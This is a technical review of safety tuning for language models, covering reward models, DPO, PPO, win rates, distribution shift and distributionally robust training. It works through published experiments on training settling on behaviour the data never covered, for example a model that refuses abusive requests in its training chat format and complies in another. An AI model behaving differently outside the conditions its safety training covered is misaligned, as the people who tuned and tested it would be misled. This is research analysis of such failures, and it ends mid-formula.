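# Testing Safety-Tuned Language Models on Toxic Prompts Unlike Their Training Data

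## Safety tuning, win rates and the kinds of distribution shift

Safety tuning is training after pretraining that aims to stop a language model from producing harmful responses. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text from the web and other large collections, and some of that text is abusive or dangerous. Developers then train the model further, usually on preference comparisons, each of which contains a prompt, two responses and a label showing which one an annotator preferred. Afterwards they test the model on toxic prompts, which contain abusive text, ask for harmful text or tend to elicit it.

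The test prompts rarely match the training comparisons, and sometimes hardly resemble them. This mismatch is called a distribution shift, which means that the test data come from a different source than the training data or mix the same material in different proportions. A model that has learned to decline to write insults in an English chat might still write them into a poem. Its test score therefore depends on both the model and how much the test data differ from the training data, and separating these two effects takes some care.

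### From imitation to preference training

Much of this work takes its aims from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, in which Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wanted an assistant to be "helpful, honest, and harmless". They say a harmless assistant avoids offensive or discriminatory text and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts. They add that what counts as harmful varies across people, cultures and settings, so every annotator judges by some standard.

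In a mild invented example, a user complains that a flatmate keeps eating his food and asks for a message that will make the flatmate feel worthless. Response A calls the flatmate a greedy pig whom nobody can stand. Response B firmly tells the flatmate to stop and offers to split the grocery bill. An annotator asked to choose the less harmful response picks B.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses only B, raising its probability word by word so that the model learns to imitate responses like it. Preference training uses both A and B. Askell and colleagues found that learning from rankings clearly beat imitation when the data placed responses on a scale from worse to better, but made little difference when the data had only two labels, such as pass and fail. Harmlessness can be judged either on a scale or with two labels.

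Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual pipeline. After SFT, developers fit a reward model, which gives any response to a prompt a numerical score. They choose its parameters to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The prompt is $x$, the preferred response is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). $\mathcal{D}$ is the stored set of comparisons, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it. The score is $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is the reward model's parameters, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If B scores 1.5 and A scores −0.5, the difference is 2, the predicted chance that an annotator picks B is 88%, and the loss on this pair is about 0.13. If the scores were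 swapped, the loss would be about 2.13.

The reward model's training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every response to the flatmate prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so the model has no natural zero that separates safe responses from unsafe ones. It can rank one response above another even when both are unsafe.

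Developers next train the language model itself, which they call the policy because it is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. They look for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the model as SFT left it. The term $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part, and $\beta$ sets how much each unit of it costs. The usual algorithm for the job is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The responses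 $y$ in this formula come fresh from the policy, so the reward model has to score text that no annotator ever compared. Rafailov and colleagues give this as one reason for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model is accurate.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. The penalised objective has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) restates in the same form:

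$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best policy $\pi^*$ is the reference model with high-reward responses made more probable, and $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ cheaply, since it is a sum over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the reward loss contains only differences between two responses to one prompt, so it cancels. Write $\rho_\theta(x,y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the number of times more probable a response is under the policy than under the reference model. Putting the policy being trained in place of $\pi^*$ then gives the DPO loss:

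$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\rho_\theta(x,y_w)}{\rho_\theta(x,y_l)}\Big)\Big]$$

Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so the bracketed term is $\log\sigma(0)$ and the loss is 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training makes B ten times as probable as it was and A a tenth as probable, the loss on that pair falls to about 0.49. Pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly get the largest updates.

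All three formulas average over $\mathcal{D}$, and none has a term for prompts that $\mathcal{D}$ leaves out.

### The datasets that recur

Many studies take $\mathcal{D}$ from the same few public collections. One is SafeRLHF, which comes from *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023). Crowdworkers marked each prompt and response as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. The safety marks also give the paper's second scoring model, a "cost model", a zero point, which a plain reward model lacks.

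PKU-SafeRLHF is the larger successor from the same group at Peking University. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) report that it has 44,600 prompts and 166,800 preference annotations, with 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. Language models wrote more than three quarters of the prompts, and Llama models wrote the responses.

HH-RLHF comes from the AI company Anthropic. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with Anthropic's models and choose between two responses at each turn. They collected about 118,000 comparisons in which workers picked the more helpful response, and about 44,000 "red-teaming" comparisons in which workers tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the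 time, so the labels are noisy.

RealToxicityPrompts is a test set with no comparisons in it. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) split about 100,000 sentences from web pages in two and used the first part of each as a prompt. They scored each prompt with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier, and labelled it toxic if the score was above 0.5. This gave 21,744 toxic prompts and 77,272 non-toxic ones. The prompts are unfinished sentences for a model to continue, not requests.

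### The win rate as an average over four ingredients

After training comes the score, and for preference-trained models that is often a win rate: the share of test prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to some other response, the comparator. The judge may be a person, a reward model, a classifier or another language model. Written out,

$$W=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim q(\cdot\mid x)}\big[J(x,y,y_0)\big]$$

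where $p$ is the distribution of test prompts, $\pi$ the model's distribution of responses, $q$ the comparator's, and $J(x,y,y_0)$ the probability that the judge picks $y$ over $y_0$. Those are the four ingredients, and the model's weights enter only through $\pi$.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue in *Preference learning made easy* that all of preference learning should be understood through win rate. They prove that only a win rate, possibly with an increasing function applied to $J$, meets two requirements. First, with one prompt and one response on each side, a higher chance of being preferred must give a higher score. Second, every prompt and response must count in proportion to how often it occurs, whether it comes from the test distribution, the model or the comparator.

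DPO's loss is therefore a poor measure of progress. Training can improve the ranking of a stored pair while shifting probability towards bad responses absent from the stored data, in which case the loss improves but the win rate drops. Zhang and Ranganath advise choosing among saved versions of a model by win rate instead. Reinforcement learning optimises a form of win rate, but in their experiments it fell well short of the theoretical results, even with a perfect judge in place of the learned reward model. They attribute the shortfall to optimisation difficulties.

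The argument is limited for safety because the proof concerns what comparisons alone can support, and comparisons don't record whether a response is acceptable. If both messages to the flatmate are vicious, the less vicious one wins. For this reason, safety is also commonly measured by the harmful response rate, which uses no comparator and is the share of test prompts that receive a response the judge labels harmful. (The safety rate is one minus this.) Dai and colleagues report both kinds of result. Over three rounds of training, the share of responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, which a win rate could not have shown.

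The proof also doesn't determine which prompts or comparator to use. Zhang and Ranganath leave both to the user, and these choices can change the win rate considerably.

### Four ways to move the number without touching the weights

$W$ is an average, so it depends on the mix of prompts in the test set. A model that wins 90% of the time on prompts like its training data and 60% on prompts in an unfamiliar style would score 84% on a test with one unfamiliar prompt in five, and 75% on a test split evenly. The generalisation gap, the score on training-like test data minus the score on shifted test data, is 30 points in both cases, but it can't be calculated from either overall score alone.

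Prompt shift is a change in the prompts between training and test. Gehman and colleagues' results for GPT-3, a 2020 model without safety tuning, show how much prompts can matter. Given 25 tries at each prompt, it produced toxic text at least once for 87% of the toxic prompts and 50% of the non-toxic ones. (A single try would give far lower figures.) Rafailov and colleagues tested a shift from forum posts to news articles. They trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 preferred the DPO policy's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time. On news articles that rate fell to 36%, and a PPO policy's rate fell from 57% to 26%. But the human-written summaries and a phrase in GPT-4's instructions also changed, so DPO's 25-point drop can't be attributed to the prompts alone.

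Response shift is a change in the responses, and even a sampling setting can cause it. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word. When Rafailov and colleagues raised it from 0 to 0.25 on the news articles, DPO's win rate fell from 36% to 31%, although the model's weights were unchanged. A more fundamental shift occurs when one model trains on another's responses. Rafailov and colleagues did not have the Anthropic models that produced the responses in HH-RLHF, so they used Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and first fine-tuned it on the preferred responses so that the reference model would at least resemble the data. That narrows the mismatch at the start of training, but the policy keeps changing while the stored responses stay the same.

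A win rate also depends on the comparator, which is the evaluator's decision more than a kind of distribution shift. Ji and colleagues tuned a model called Alpaca2 on PKU-SafeRLHF, and it beat the untuned model on harmlessness 94.0% of the time. It beat a copy tuned on BeaverTails, an older dataset, 86.5% of the time. The lower rate is expected, since the BeaverTails copy is a stronger opponent than the untuned model. But the related model Alpaca1, also tuned on PKU-SafeRLHF, won 86.5% of the time against its untuned version and 88.4% against its BeaverTails version, even though the BeaverTails version itself beat the untuned one 83.7% of the time. If a single strength score per model explained every result, Alpaca1 tuned on PKU-SafeRLHF should have beaten the BeaverTails version only about 55% of the time. A win rate against one comparator therefore doesn't reliably predict the win rate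 against another, and a win rate reported without its comparator is not very informative.

Judge shift is a change in how well a judge fits what it judges. It can happen when the standard for judging changes. Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether DPO or PPO summaries better captured the important points, and DPO won 47% of the comparisons. When they asked GPT-4 to consider conciseness too, DPO won 54%, which reversed the result for outputs from the same two models. With human judges, DPO won 58%. Human judges' standards can also change. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers told crowdworkers to prefer thoughtful harmless responses to evasive ones, and they suspected that this instruction alone had lowered one of their models' scores and raised another's.

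In other cases the standard for judging responses stays the same, but the responses differ from those the reward model was trained on. Bai and colleagues gave their reward models two human-written answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. The reward models scored a fluent, detailed but subtly wrong answer far higher than one whose writer admitted not knowing. Bai and colleagues thought this might be because the reward models had been trained only on text written by language models. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, had already called distribution shift a more severe problem for the reward model than for the policy. If the reward model still works, further training can sometimes correct a faulty policy, but a policy trained with a faulty reward model learns its errors.

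### Out of distribution, relative to what?

Researchers call test data in-distribution when they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution when they don't. An insult from a Reddit thread is out-of-distribution for a model tuned on PKU-SafeRLHF but in-distribution for one tuned on Reddit threads. The label therefore needs a stated training set, and a dataset's name may not be specific enough. Ji and colleagues' *PKU-SafeRLHF* paper reports 166,800 preference annotations, while the main release on PKU-Alignment's *PKU-SafeRLHF* page has about 164,000 rows. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) describes 83,400 entries, and *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) uses a version of 10,000.

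*Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* also uses a typical test of this kind. Its reward model starts from PKU-SafeRLHF, and its test prompts come from Anthropic's red-teaming conversations and two safety benchmarks, Do-Not-Answer and Salad-Bench. All three sources are nominally out-of-distribution. However, Dai and colleagues took most of their first-round prompts for SafeRLHF from open safety datasets, including ones from Anthropic's red-teaming research, so a related dataset like PKU-SafeRLHF may share material with the Anthropic test prompts. A search for duplicates would be needed to tell how new the test is.

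A prompt can also be unlike a model's safety-tuning data but similar to its pretraining data. The prompts in RealToxicityPrompts come from a web collection built to imitate GPT-2's pretraining data, and GPT-3 was trained on an expanded version of that data. The prompts therefore resemble what models like these saw in pretraining, even where the safety tuning included nothing similar.

For commercial models, it is nearly impossible for outsiders to establish that test prompts are unlike the training data. They usually cannot inspect the pretraining text or the comparisons used for safety tuning, and either may include a public benchmark. Even with the openly distributed LLaMA model, Dai and colleagues listed the inaccessible pretraining data as a limitation. An outside tester can defend a narrower claim, such as that the prompts are absent from a named public dataset or were written after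 the model's release. The later date rules out copies in the training data but not similar text. The classifier used to judge toxicity can be just as opaque. The comments used to train Perspective API are proprietary, so an outsider who scores a new kind of text with it cannot tell whether its training data included anything similar.

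## Theory: what preference training leaves undecided outside its data

The DPO loss uses only the two responses in each stored comparison. Other responses to the prompt still change in probability during training because a policy's probabilities must sum to one, but the loss does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided among them.

### One comparison and three responses

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, reduce the problem to a case small enough to work by hand. There is no prompt and there are only three possible responses. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The data consist of one comparison, in which the first response beats the second. If $a$ and $b$ are the policy's probabilities for those two responses, the equal reference probabilities cancel and the DPO loss is

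$$\log\!\big(1+(b/a)^{\beta}\big)$$

This is zero whenever $b$ is zero and $a$ is not.

| Policy | First response | Second response | Third response | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always the preferred response | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly the unseen response | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

The last two policies have the same perfect loss. If the third response were a threat, nothing in the data would count against it.

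PPO can't produce the last policy. The best policy under its penalised objective only rescales the reference model's probabilities, so a response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero. Xu and colleagues prove that the policies PPO can find are a proper subset of those that minimise the DPO loss. To show that they are a subset, they take a reward model that fits the comparisons as well as possible and find the best policy for it. By the substitution behind DPO, that policy's DPO loss equals the reward model's loss, which is already minimal. The subset is proper because the three-response example has a DPO solution that PPO can't reach.

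The example works only if a reference probability is exactly zero, but a language model normally gives every string at least a tiny probability. Suppose the third response had a reference probability of one in a million. No comparison includes it, so a reward model can give it any score without affecting its own loss. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the third response scores about 1.5 higher than the first, the penalised optimum gives the third a probability of roughly 0.9. So when every response has a nonzero reference probability, PPO's solutions are a smaller set than DPO's only if something limits the reward model's scores.

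Much smaller errors matter for responses that the reference model already gives fairly often. The penalised optimum weights each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so overrating an unseen response by 0.3 with $\beta$ at 0.1 multiplies its weight by $e^{3}$, or about 20. A response that should have come up 1% of the time then comes up about 17% of the time. With $\beta$ at 1, the same error multiplies the weight by only 1.35. The penalty therefore protects best against responses that are very rare under the reference model, and harmful responses to a toxic prompt may not be rare.

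Xu and colleagues also ran a small test with eight prompts and eight responses. They made one response correct for each prompt, built a dataset covering only some of the possible pairs, and trained small neural networks with both methods. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model overrated some uncovered responses too, but PPO, held back by the penalty, still learned the correct policy. This shows that the problem doesn't need a reference probability of zero. However, each prompt entered the network as an arbitrary label with no resemblance to the others, which is very unlike language. (Their experiments with real language models on SafeRLHF are a separate matter.)

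### From possible solutions to the ones training finds

Even when a bad solution exists, training may never reach it. In the three-response case, suppose the policy has one adjustable score per response, the reference model now gives the third response a tiny positive probability, and gradient descent starts from that model. The loss depends only on the first two scores. Each step raises the first score, lowers the second by the same amount, and leaves the third unchanged. The third response's probability then only shrinks, and the policy moves toward the first response, as intended.

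This result changes with the starting point and the length of training. In an invented example, the reference model refuses a toxic prompt 1% of the time, gives one abusive answer 90% of the time and gives another 9% of the time. The data contain one comparison, in which an annotator preferred the refusal to the more common abusive answer. Once training has multiplied the refusal's weight by 10 and divided the rejected answer's by 10, the weights are 0.10 for the refusal and 0.09 for each abusive answer. The refusal now has a probability of 36%, but the abusive answer that no annotator saw has risen from 9% to 32%. If training continues until both factors are 100, the refusal reaches 91% and the unseen answer falls to 8%.

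*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the same effect in DPO. Making a rejected response less likely can make other outputs more likely, particularly those that were already probable after supervised fine-tuning. The preferred response can also become less likely, since DPO only guarantees that its probability rises relative to that of the rejected one.

In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove a broader version of the point. They assume that the reference model gives every response some probability, that no response appears in more than one comparison, and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. Any policy then minimizes the DPO loss if it gives zero probability to every rejected response and nonzero probability to every preferred one. Such a policy can put nearly all its probability on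 responses that don't appear in the data. Changing $\beta$ affects how quickly training approaches such a policy, but doesn't rule it out.

They also analyze gradient descent in a model that picks each word independently of the others. Suppose the preferred response is "please tidy up today" and the rejected one is "please tidy up pig". Training makes "today" more probable and "pig" less probable in every position. Eventually "today today today today" becomes far more probable than the preferred response. Gradient descent does reach this bad solution, because of how the model shares its parameters between responses.

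Real language models share parameters too, in much more useful ways, and this is the best reason to expect safety tuning to carry over to new material. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen. Suppose two numbers describe a response, its share of abuse and its share of courtesy. In the data, a response that is half abusive and half courteous is preferred to one that is entirely abusive. A model that scores responses by a weighted sum of these two numbers will learn that courtesy is better, and will rate an entirely courteous response highest even though the data contain none. The paper's example has this structure, but its two reward weights need swapping, because as printed they make the unseen response the worst of the three.

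They then tested the idea with 100 artificial responses, each described by 16 numerical features. The comparisons covered only 50 of them, and the best response was among the other 50. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning made the best response more probable, while the preferred responses in the data became less probable. A fall in the probability of preferred responses is therefore not always a bad sign. But when they removed the features from a similar test with 500 responses, DPO raised the average probability of the unseen responses regardless of quality.

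Whether safety tuning carries over to prompts unlike the training data thus depends on which similarities the model has learned. A politely worded threat would score very well on the two features above.

### How much of the response space the data must cover

*The Importance of Online Data* also gives conditions under which training is guaranteed to work. It separates offline methods such as DPO from online methods such as PPO, which sample fresh responses during training. The stored responses come from the reference model in this analysis. Global coverage holds if there is a constant $C$ such that, for every possible policy $\pi$, every training prompt $x$ and every response $y$,

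$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

Song and colleagues prove that this condition is both necessary and sufficient for DPO. If the reward implied by the DPO policy has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the reference model's responses, the policy falls short of the best one by at most an amount proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

The three-response example allows the implied rewards to be wildly wrong and assumes that one response always beats the other. To answer this objection and show that the condition is necessary, they give their own version, in which the errors are small. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the implied rewards of two covered responses are both 0.01 too low, these responses together lose about 9.5% of the probability, which goes to a third response that the reference model never gives. The difference between the two rewards is still exactly right,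 so the DPO loss doesn't change, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model is now infinite.

Online training needs a weaker assumption than DPO, because the bound on the ratio has to hold only for policies within a certain divergence of the reference model. If the reward model's scores all lie between $-R$ and $R$, the best policy for it has a divergence of at most $2R/\beta$ from the reference model, so it stays in that region. The guarantee then has the same form as DPO's, with a constant that is never larger and may be much smaller.

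These guarantees cover worst cases, and their constants can be enormous. If a reference model gives each word of a 50-word response a probability of one in ten, the whole response has a probability of $10^{-50}$, so $C$ must be at least $10^{50}$ and DPO's guarantee is useless in practice. The online guarantee can also be weak. With $R$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the policy can still make an unseen response up to $e^{20}$ (about 485 million) times as probable as before.

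A more basic limit for safety is that both guarantees concern average performance on the distribution of prompts the model trained on. They specify how well responses to those prompts must be covered, but they don't apply to a kind of toxic prompt that training left out.

Song and colleagues found some practical support for the theory. They added a penalty to DPO for moving away from the reference model, computed on fresh responses from the policy. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, this raised the win rate judged by GPT-4 from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the divergence from 69 to 49. The method needed no new preference labels, but it still scored below full online training, so coverage may be only part of the explanation.

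*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with the earlier coverage paper, argues that coverage can't fully explain the difference between online and offline training. It proves that both have the same best solutions, whatever the data cover, if the reward models and policies can represent the same set of reward functions and optimisation is perfect. The two results are compatible because the coverage theorem bounds the reward model's scores, so the reward models and policies no longer represent the same set. In any case, online sampling adds no human judgements, since a reward model trained on the same comparisons labels the new responses.

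Yet online training did better in their experiments, even when both methods used the same starting model, comparisons and DPO optimiser. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt and trained on the ones the reward model ranked highest and lowest. Nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference. Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a reward model can learn more from the same data than a policy can. Recognising abuse may well be easier than responding to it appropriately, but these experiments covered only summarisation.

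### Training for the worst case

Distributionally robust training tackles the mismatch directly. Instead of minimising the average loss on the stored comparisons, it minimises the average loss on the worst distribution in some neighbourhood of them:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{P:\;D(P,P_0)\le\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

Here $z$ is a comparison, $\ell$ is its DPO loss, $P_0$ is the distribution of the training data, and $D$ measures the distance between two distributions. The uncertainty set contains the distributions within a radius $\delta$ of $P_0$, where $\delta$ sets how large a shift to prepare for. The guarantee covers only distributions in this set, so it depends heavily on the choice of $D$.

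*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) develops two robust versions of direct preference optimization (DPO). The first, KLDPO, measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In practice, it gives more weight to training comparisons with a high loss. When its temperature setting is 1, a comparison with a loss of 2.1 counts about seven times as much as one with a loss of 0.1. This helps if deployment brings more of the hard cases already in the data, but reweighting cannot add comparisons that the data lacks. The second, WDPO, uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the data points themselves would have to move. In practice, it penalizes sharp changes in the loss when a comparison changes slightly. This extends beyond the training examples, but only to their near neighbours in the model's numerical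 representation of text.

Other methods use narrower sets. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) designs its version of DPO to be robust to shifts in prompts, while *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) allows only the preference labels to shift and treats the prompts and responses as reliable. The argument for this is that more data can fill gaps in the prompts and responses but won't settle disagreements about what people prefer. That is reasonable for ordinary disagreement over style, but less reassuring when the data lack a whole category of harm.

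The most inclusive of these methods is TPO. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, allow for changes in the mix of groups in the data, in the prompts and in the labels. They keep the response pairs fixed, however, because the stored dataset fixes them. The protection against label changes does remove one problem with DPO, whose loss always improves as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses grows. If up to a share $\delta$ of the labels might be reversed, the best value for the gap (the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss) is finite:

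$$\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\qquad\text{for } 0<\delta<\tfrac12$$

When $\delta$ is 0.05, this is about 2.9. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that still means multiplying the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by about six trillion. The target concerns only those two responses, so it leaves the probability of a third as undecided as before.

TPO outperformed DPO in tests with a small Qwen model and comparisons built from a dataset of emotional texts. After the researchers replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, TPO ranked 85.5% of pairs correctly and DPO 83.2%. When they shifted the groups, changing prompts and labels together, TPO scored 85.3% and DPO 82.6%. These gains are modest and the shifts were mild. The tests also measured how well a policy ranks given pairs, not what it writes.

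Robust training also has drawbacks. For WDPO and KLDPO, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues proved only that the error in the learned parameters shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error bound takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for ordinary DPO. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, have since proved a faster rate that removes this difference under favourable conditions, so much of the apparent difference came from the earlier proof. The proofs still assume simplified policies and good coverage, meaning that the stored pairs already differ in every feature the policy uses. TPO also needs more computation because it searches, in several steps, for a damaging change to each prompt before every update of the policy.

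The radius is hard to choose, too. A small one may exclude the shift that occurs, while a large one can keep the model from learning much. In TPO, for example, if half the labels might be wrong, the best gap between preferred and rejected responses is zero. Fisch and colleagues face a similar choice in a method that trains against the worst of several plausible reward models. Too small a set may contain no good reward model, but if the set is too varied, almost any change from the reference model scores badly under at least one reward model, so the policy hardly changes.

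### Same training score, different behaviour

As argued above, policies with equal training scores can behave differently outside the training data. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built language models in which this happens. They first fine-tuned a model on transcripts from several invented characters, each with its own rule about which questions to answer. The resulting model acted as one character or another more or less at random. They then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

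In the simplest case, a character called Alice answers multiple-choice questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and a second character, Bob, does the reverse. The questions under the two labels are identical. Training on label A alone made the model act as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B. It could still answer the questions labelled B, since it answered the same ones when they were labelled A. The researchers found the same pattern in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and in a version that replaced the labels with two different sets of questions.

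Alice and Bob score differently in training, so reward alone explains which one the model ends up acting as. A second experiment, with questions labelled by year, is closer to the three-response problem. Its three characters answer questions up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively. The last two behave identically on 2025 questions and earn the same reward, but the 2025 character refuses 2026 questions while the 2026 character answers them. The initial transcripts included three times as many from the 2025 character as from the 2026 character. After training on 2025 questions, the model acted as the 2025 character 81% of the time.

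The reward was equal for both, so it could not have determined that choice. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, in an idealised mixture of this kind, training increases the lead of whichever top-scoring character starts out more common. The starting model determines what the training data leave undecided, much as it did with the two abusive answers.

The researchers planted the characters and labels themselves and rewarded correct answers instead of using preference comparisons, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary safety tuning fails this way. In safety tuning, an equivalent failure would be a model that refuses abusive requests in the chat format used for training but complies in another format. It would get the same training score as a model that refuses in both.

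When the researchers trained the model again on questions from 2026, it switched to the 2026 character 96% of the time and began answering those questions. But its accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero throughout.

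## Experiments with mismatched training and test comparisons

Response shift and prompt shift can both lower a safety-tuned model's score, and many experiments mix them. If the model would rarely write the stored responses, training mostly adjusts the probabilities of responses that have little effect on its output. But either shift can occur alone. A model can be trained on other models' responses and tested on prompts from the same dataset (response shift only), or trained on its own responses and tested on unfamiliar prompts (prompt shift only).

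### Comparisons written by other models

Xu and colleagues, whose three-response example showed how DPO can favour a response that no comparison covers, also tested DPO and PPO on a real language model. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, a public set of general instructions and responses, then trained it on SafeRLHF. To merge SafeRLHF's helpfulness and safety rankings into one, they preferred the more helpful response if both were safe, and otherwise the safer one. They rated the results using scoring models released by the SafeRLHF group. The helpfulness scores are relative to Beaver, that group's own safety-tuned model, so a positive score means more helpful than Beaver.

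| Training | Safety rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after extra SFT on SafeRLHF's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterated DPO, first round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterated DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
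| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after the extra SFT | 99.6% | 4.47 |

The extra SFT raised DPO's safety rate by 16.4 points. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a smaller mismatch, because the reference model now writes responses more like those in the comparisons. But fine-tuning on safe responses also makes a model safer directly. Elsewhere in the paper, they report a safety rate of 52.1% for a fine-tuned Llama-2 model, apparently this one before any DPO. If so, the extra SFT had already added 10.5 of the 16.4 points before DPO started. DPO then added 19.7 points to the model with extra SFT and 13.8 to the Alpaca model, so the smaller mismatch would account for about six points.

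Filtering, which doesn't change who wrote the responses, had a larger effect. When both responses in a pair are unsafe, DPO still raises the probability of one relative to the other, and removing these pairs improved both safety and helpfulness. Removing pairs of two safe responses raised safety by another 15 points, but it also removed every comparison that ranked responses by helpfulness, and the helpfulness score fell from 2.46 to −2.86.

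Iterated DPO replaces the stored responses with new ones, which the fine-tuned model writes and a reward model labels. The model produced by each round becomes the reference model for the next. The fairest comparison is between the first round, which scored 86.7% on safety, and DPO on the stored pairs from the same starting model, which scored 71.8%. The labels still changed along with the responses, because a reward model replaced the human annotators. After four rounds the model was almost perfectly safe by this measure but slightly less helpful than the Alpaca model it came from.

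PPO reached 99.5% without the extra SFT. This result would be expected if the mismatch matters, because PPO trains on the policy's own responses and so depends less on how well the starting model matches the data. Results were similar for the older Llama-1. DPO on filtered pairs reached 93.1%, iterated DPO 100% and PPO 98.6%, and only PPO scored above zero for helpfulness. Xu and colleagues did not use the scoring models in training, but those models also learned from SafeRLHF's labels, so they may make some of the same errors as the reward model that PPO and iterated DPO used.

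### Re-ranking in place of resampling

Writing and labelling new responses throughout training is expensive. Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025) try to avoid most of this cost in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model* (a later title for the preference re-ranking paper cited earlier). They assume DPO mainly changes which responses a model ranks highest and hardly changes the range of responses it writes. If that's true, developers can sample responses once from the starting model and re-rank them throughout training.

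The re-ranking needs a cheap judge. Deng and colleagues attach a simple linear classifier to each layer of the language model, feed it the layer's internal activity at the last token of a response, and combine the classifiers' outputs into one safety score. For each pair, the two scores give a probability $\gamma$ that the response labelled as preferred is really the safer one. The loss then splits its weight between the two possible orders:

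$$\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x,y_w,y_l)+(1-\gamma)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x,y_l,y_w)$$

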